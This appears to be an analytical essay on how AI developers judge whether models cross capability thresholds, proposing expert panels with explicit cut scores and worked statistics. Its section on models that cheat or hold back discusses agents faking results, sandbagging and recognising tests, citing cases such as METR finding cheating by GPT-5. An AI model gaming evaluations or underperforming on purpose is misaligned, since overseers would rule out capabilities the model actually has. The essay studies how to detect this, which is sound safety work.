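Anthropic had acknowledged this problem in April. The system card published with Claude Mythos Preview says the main reason for placing the model below the threshold was that staff used it every day and it didn't seem close to replacing them. Anthropic had less confidence in this determination than in any earlier one, and found it "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". In July, Anthropic again concluded that a model, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers.

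A test can also show that a model has a capability, especially when the task closely copies the dangerous act. But a pass doesn't always show this. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw in some code. If the task was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce the solution from memory, which doesn't show that it can discover new flaws.

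### Expert grades without a cut score

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and expressed "some uncertainty" about this.

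Anthropic had teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, and experts graded their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model hasn't reached CB-2 but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed its conclusion.

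This exercise has much of what a standard-setting panel needs, because experts read finished work and judged it. But without a cut score, outsiders can't tell whether a 4 from the next model would matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would require developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out. Developers would also report how closely graders agreed, what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and whether they had settled this in advance.

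Stating two cut scores would be more honest than stating one. If a score of 6 out of 10 or higher ruled the capability in and a score of 3 or lower ruled it out, a 4 or 5 would call for more testing. Gekker and colleagues argue that people should debate a threshold while designing the evaluation. Once the results are in, experts should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it.

### Staff surveys

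Staff surveys are a weak basis for a decision about a capability threshold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The problems included the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's research had also shown that people answering such surveys are poorly calibrated.

Even accurate answers would need converting, because staff report how much faster they work, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how much faster its models improve. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold speed-up in labor would make progress 1.75 times as fast, though Redwood doubts that staff were four times as fast.

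*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works in the other direction. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. To double overall progress through software alone, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so under a simple model their labor would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because good ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. A survey answer of "four times" would therefore fall just short of the threshold under Redwood's conversion and near the bottom of Cotra's range for meeting it.

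### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the policy as defining this as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the company may either "observe or expect" it.

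On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. But as Zinner points out, Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

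Five days earlier, METR had published an outside assessment of the pace so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and analyzed internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

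We can't tell from these figures whether the pace has doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the same problem arising in August, when Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

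The experts also disagree, which Gekker and colleagues hoped to prevent. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had crossed it, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward no. Readers can't weigh the evidence themselves because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

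A panel couldn't resolve this dispute by sorting work samples, because no sample shows how fast a company is progressing. The panel could help with narrower thresholds that describe what a model's work is like.

### A panel for one threshold

Suppose the threshold is that a model can complete research projects of several weeks to a professional's standard. The organizers might write four levels:

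| Level | What the work shows |
|---|---|
| 1. Start again | Main results are missing, wrong or unsupported |
| 2. Needs supervision | Parts are usable, but a professional must correct a major choice, such as what to measure |
| 3. Professional | A research leader would act on the results after an ordinary review |
| 4. Exceptional | Specialists would also change how they approach the problem |

The capability threshold is the boundary between levels 2 and 3. The level descriptions should say whether strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. Jo and Wilson describe two models of skill from psychology, one in which a task requires every relevant skill and one in which any single skill is enough. Research mostly fits the first model, since a clever analysis can't make up for an invalid experiment, and the level 3 description should say so.

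The organizers choose 20 unpublished projects so that agents can't find the answers online. Two people, one senior and one junior, and two AI agents complete each project, which produces 80 work samples. Paying people for their 40 samples would probably be the largest expense, because the projects are long.

A separate group of judges then compares the versions of each project in pairs. The organizers use the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into values and set the average of each project's two human versions to zero, so a sample with a value of 0.5 is somewhat better than that average. Judges never have to compare a biology project with a programming one, but this works only if the human authors were about equally good across projects.

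Everyone who judges the work sees it in the same format, without names, and panelists also don't see the values. After classifying a sample, each panelist guesses whether a person or an AI produced it. If panelists are harsher on work they believe to be AI-made, even when the guess is wrong, the organizers will know that this belief affects the classifications. Someone else checks the agents' transcripts for copied or faked results before the samples reach the panel.

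Two panels of 16 researchers each classify the samples. The panels have different facilitators and no contact with each other. In the first round, each panelist classifies 10 of the 40 samples from half of the projects, in random order. The panelists then discuss some of these samples and may revise their classifications. In the last round, each panelist classifies 10 new samples from the other projects, which tests whether they can apply the standard to work they haven't discussed. Each round produces 160 classifications per panel.

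Ten classifications are too few to estimate one panelist's cut score, so the analyst fits a mixed model to all of a panel's classifications from the last round. If each sample takes half a day to read, the two panels need 320 person-days, not counting training and discussion.

The organizers also keep 20 classified samples secret for later panels to classify again, as NAEP did with its old essays. Suppose the first panels put these samples at level 3 or above 50 percent of the time, and a panel two years later puts the same samples there 62 percent of the time. The log odds have risen by 0.49. If each unit of value adds 2 to the log odds, the later panel's cut score is about 0.24 units lower.

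### Working out the decision

Suppose one panel's cut score is −0.65 and the other's is −0.15. The average is −0.40, and the standard error is 0.25, half the difference between the two cut scores. The average is below zero because work can be good enough without matching the average human version. Judges would prefer work at this cut score to a sample at zero about 40 percent of the time.

A new model then completes all 20 projects once, and its average value is 0.20. Its values have a standard deviation of 0.9, so the standard error is 0.9/√20, or 0.20. The model is 0.6 units above the cut score, and the two errors combine like this:

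standard error of the difference = √(0.25² + 0.20²) = 0.32

The difference is 1.87 standard errors (0.6/0.32). Under a normal approximation, the probability that the model is above the cut is about 0.97.

That figure is too high, because an error estimated from only two panels is very uncertain: the panels might have agreed or disagreed by luck. A t distribution, which allows for this, lowers the probability to about 0.91. The organizers could improve the error estimate by pooling the differences between the panels on all three cut scores, if the three are about equally hard to set.

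Neither calculation allows for a bias that all the judges share. Suppose polished AI prose makes the model's work seem 0.4 units better than it is, both to the people comparing samples and to the panelists. The real margin is then 0.2:

| Assumption about shared bias | Margin | Standard error | Probability above the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 in the model's favor | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
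| 0.4 against the model | 1.0 | 0.32 | More than 0.99 |
| Unknown direction, standard deviation of 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The organizers could detect this bias if only the people comparing samples had it, because panelists would then demand higher values from AI samples than from human ones. If the panelists shared the bias, that difference would not appear. To measure a shared bias, the organizers could have an editor rewrite some of the human reports in the model's style without changing the content, much as Bramley's colleagues made paired versions of exam scripts. Comparing the judgments of the two versions would show roughly how much the style affects them.

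The wording of the instructions can also bias the result, as Jo and Wilson warn. The organizers could limit this by having different people write the project briefs.

The company also has to decide how sure it needs to be. Suppose it considers missing a real capability nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. It should then add safeguards whenever the probability that the model is above the cut exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. With a standard error of 0.32, a model reaches that probability at 0.41 units below the cut, so the rule-out score is −0.81. If the company also requires a probability of 0.90 to declare the threshold crossed, the rule-in score is about 0.01.

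The new model's value of 0.20 is above the rule-in score. But if the editing experiment showed a bias of 0.4 in the model's favor, the corrected value of −0.20 would fall between the two scores, and the company would add safeguards and keep testing. The company could publish both scores before it tests the model, as long as it plans the number of projects in advance.

### Slow panels and fast releases

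A panel like this may seem too slow to be useful, since the panelists would need 10 working days just to read. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 working days, and it based its assessment mostly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and what it already knew about earlier models. It published its summaries for Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on June 9, September 1 and November 9, 2026, with gaps of only about twelve and ten weeks.

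The panels don't have to meet for every release, though. Once they have set the cut score, a new model only has to complete the projects and go through pairwise comparisons. If five judges per project each compared the model's version with both human versions, there would be 200 comparisons. At two hours each, a total of ten judges could finish in a week.

A fixed scale would also help with thresholds that can count as met when a company expects a model to reach them. If each of the last few models had gained about 0.5 units and the newest were at −0.70, outsiders could see why the company expected its next model to pass −0.40. They could also check the forecast once that model came out.

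### Levels that no sample has reached

A panel can't place a cut score reliably if no sample is good enough for the level. Suppose the best samples have a value of 1.0 and panelists call them exceptional (level 4) 30 percent of the time. The cut score for level 4 would be about 1.42 if each unit of value adds 2 to the log odds of that classification, but 1.85 if each unit adds only 1. Nobody has classified any work in that range, so the cut score depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

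Human work solves this problem for level 3, since professionals already do research to a professional's standard. It doesn't help with a threshold such as replacing a company's entire research staff, because the work of hundreds of people over a year won't fit in a work sample. The organizers could instead use the panel only to set a rule-out score. A model that can't complete individual projects to a professional's standard presumably can't replace the staff, but a model could complete them and still be unable to choose or coordinate projects. METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, so performance on well-defined tasks may improve well before the rest of the job.

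### The best run or a typical one

The same model can fall on either side of a cut depending on which of its runs the judges see. Suppose a model's scores on repeated runs of a project have a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of ten runs would score about 0.77 above the model's average on each project. A model with a typical score of −0.90 would be below the rule-out score of −0.81, but its best runs would average about −0.13, which is above the cut.

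The threat should determine whether organizers judge an agent by its typical runs or its best run. A company worried that the agent could replace its researchers should care about typical runs, because nobody will read ten versions of every project. An attacker may need only one success and may be able to test each attempt, so the best run matters more. For cases in between, the agent could make ten attempts and choose which one to submit. The result would then also reflect how well it recognizes its own good work.

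### Models that cheat or hold back

Cheating can inflate a model's value, and even an agent that rarely cheats may do so at least once in a long test. An agent that cheats in 1 percent of its runs has about an 18 percent chance of cheating at least once in 20 projects, and one that cheats in 4 percent of its runs has about a 56 percent chance.

One undetected case of cheating wouldn't usually change the decision. A faked result that raised a project's value by 3 units would raise the average over 20 projects by 0.15. Frequent cheating could change it, so someone needs to read every transcript and rerun key results. If the agent cheated on a project, it would be better to count the project as level 1, or have the agent try again with the shortcut removed, than to drop it, because agents may cheat mostly on the projects they can't do.

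A model that holds back is more dangerous, because it can lead a company to rule out a capability that the model has. If holding back lowered a model's value by 0.5 units in the panel study, the drop would exceed the 0.41-unit safety margin between the cut and the rule-out score.

METR looked for signs of both problems when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in the results. But METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

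The organizers could also run every project twice with different descriptions of its purpose, to check whether the model works less hard for some purposes. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference over 20 projects would have a standard error of about 0.16, so a gap of 0.5 would be easy to detect. This wouldn't catch a model that held back under both descriptions, for example because it recognized a test.

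Models often recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the Mythos 5.2 system card, in which 43 percent of transcripts from an automated behavioral audit showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 36 percent. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes what the model does, or in which direction. The rate may be different in research projects, since these transcripts came only from the audit.

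Sampling from ordinary work would avoid some of the problem. A company whose staff give agents real projects every day could send the judges a random sample of the finished ones, and the agent would have had no test to recognize. But staff tend to give agents the projects they expect the agents to do well, and few of those projects would have human versions for comparison.

### One cut score for many models, or a new panel for each

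Evaluators could instead have a new panel classify each model's work directly and skip the cut score. The panelists would see what the new model produces, including kinds of mistakes earlier models never made. The evaluators also wouldn't need pairwise values or human versions of every project.

But a new panel has its own standard, which makes models harder to compare. If two models each have a standard error of 0.20 and the company uses the same cut score for both, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.28. If a different pair of panels judges each model and each pair adds an error of 0.25, the standard error rises to 0.45. A new model could then seem less capable than its predecessor just because its panels were stricter. A company under pressure to release a model might also be tempted to blame an unwelcome result on the panel and convene another.

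A reusable cut score has the opposite risk, because any error in it affects every decision made with it. If the first panels set the cut 0.3 units too high, the company will be slow to recognize the capability in model after model. The projects can also leak into training data, so the organizers would need to keep them secret and replace a few each year.

The two approaches work best together. The company would use the reusable cut score for most models and convene new panels when a model scores between the rule-out and rule-in scores, or when its work looks unlike anything in the original set. The new panels would also classify the secret samples, to show whether the standard has changed.

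Some of that change may be legitimate. As more researchers work with AI, research leaders may come to expect far more from a project of several weeks than they did in 2026, and later panels would then set a higher cut. The later standard may be the right one for deciding whether to replace staff. But if the company is deciding whether a model could do something dangerous, it should keep the old cut, because the work stays just as dangerous when professionals improve.
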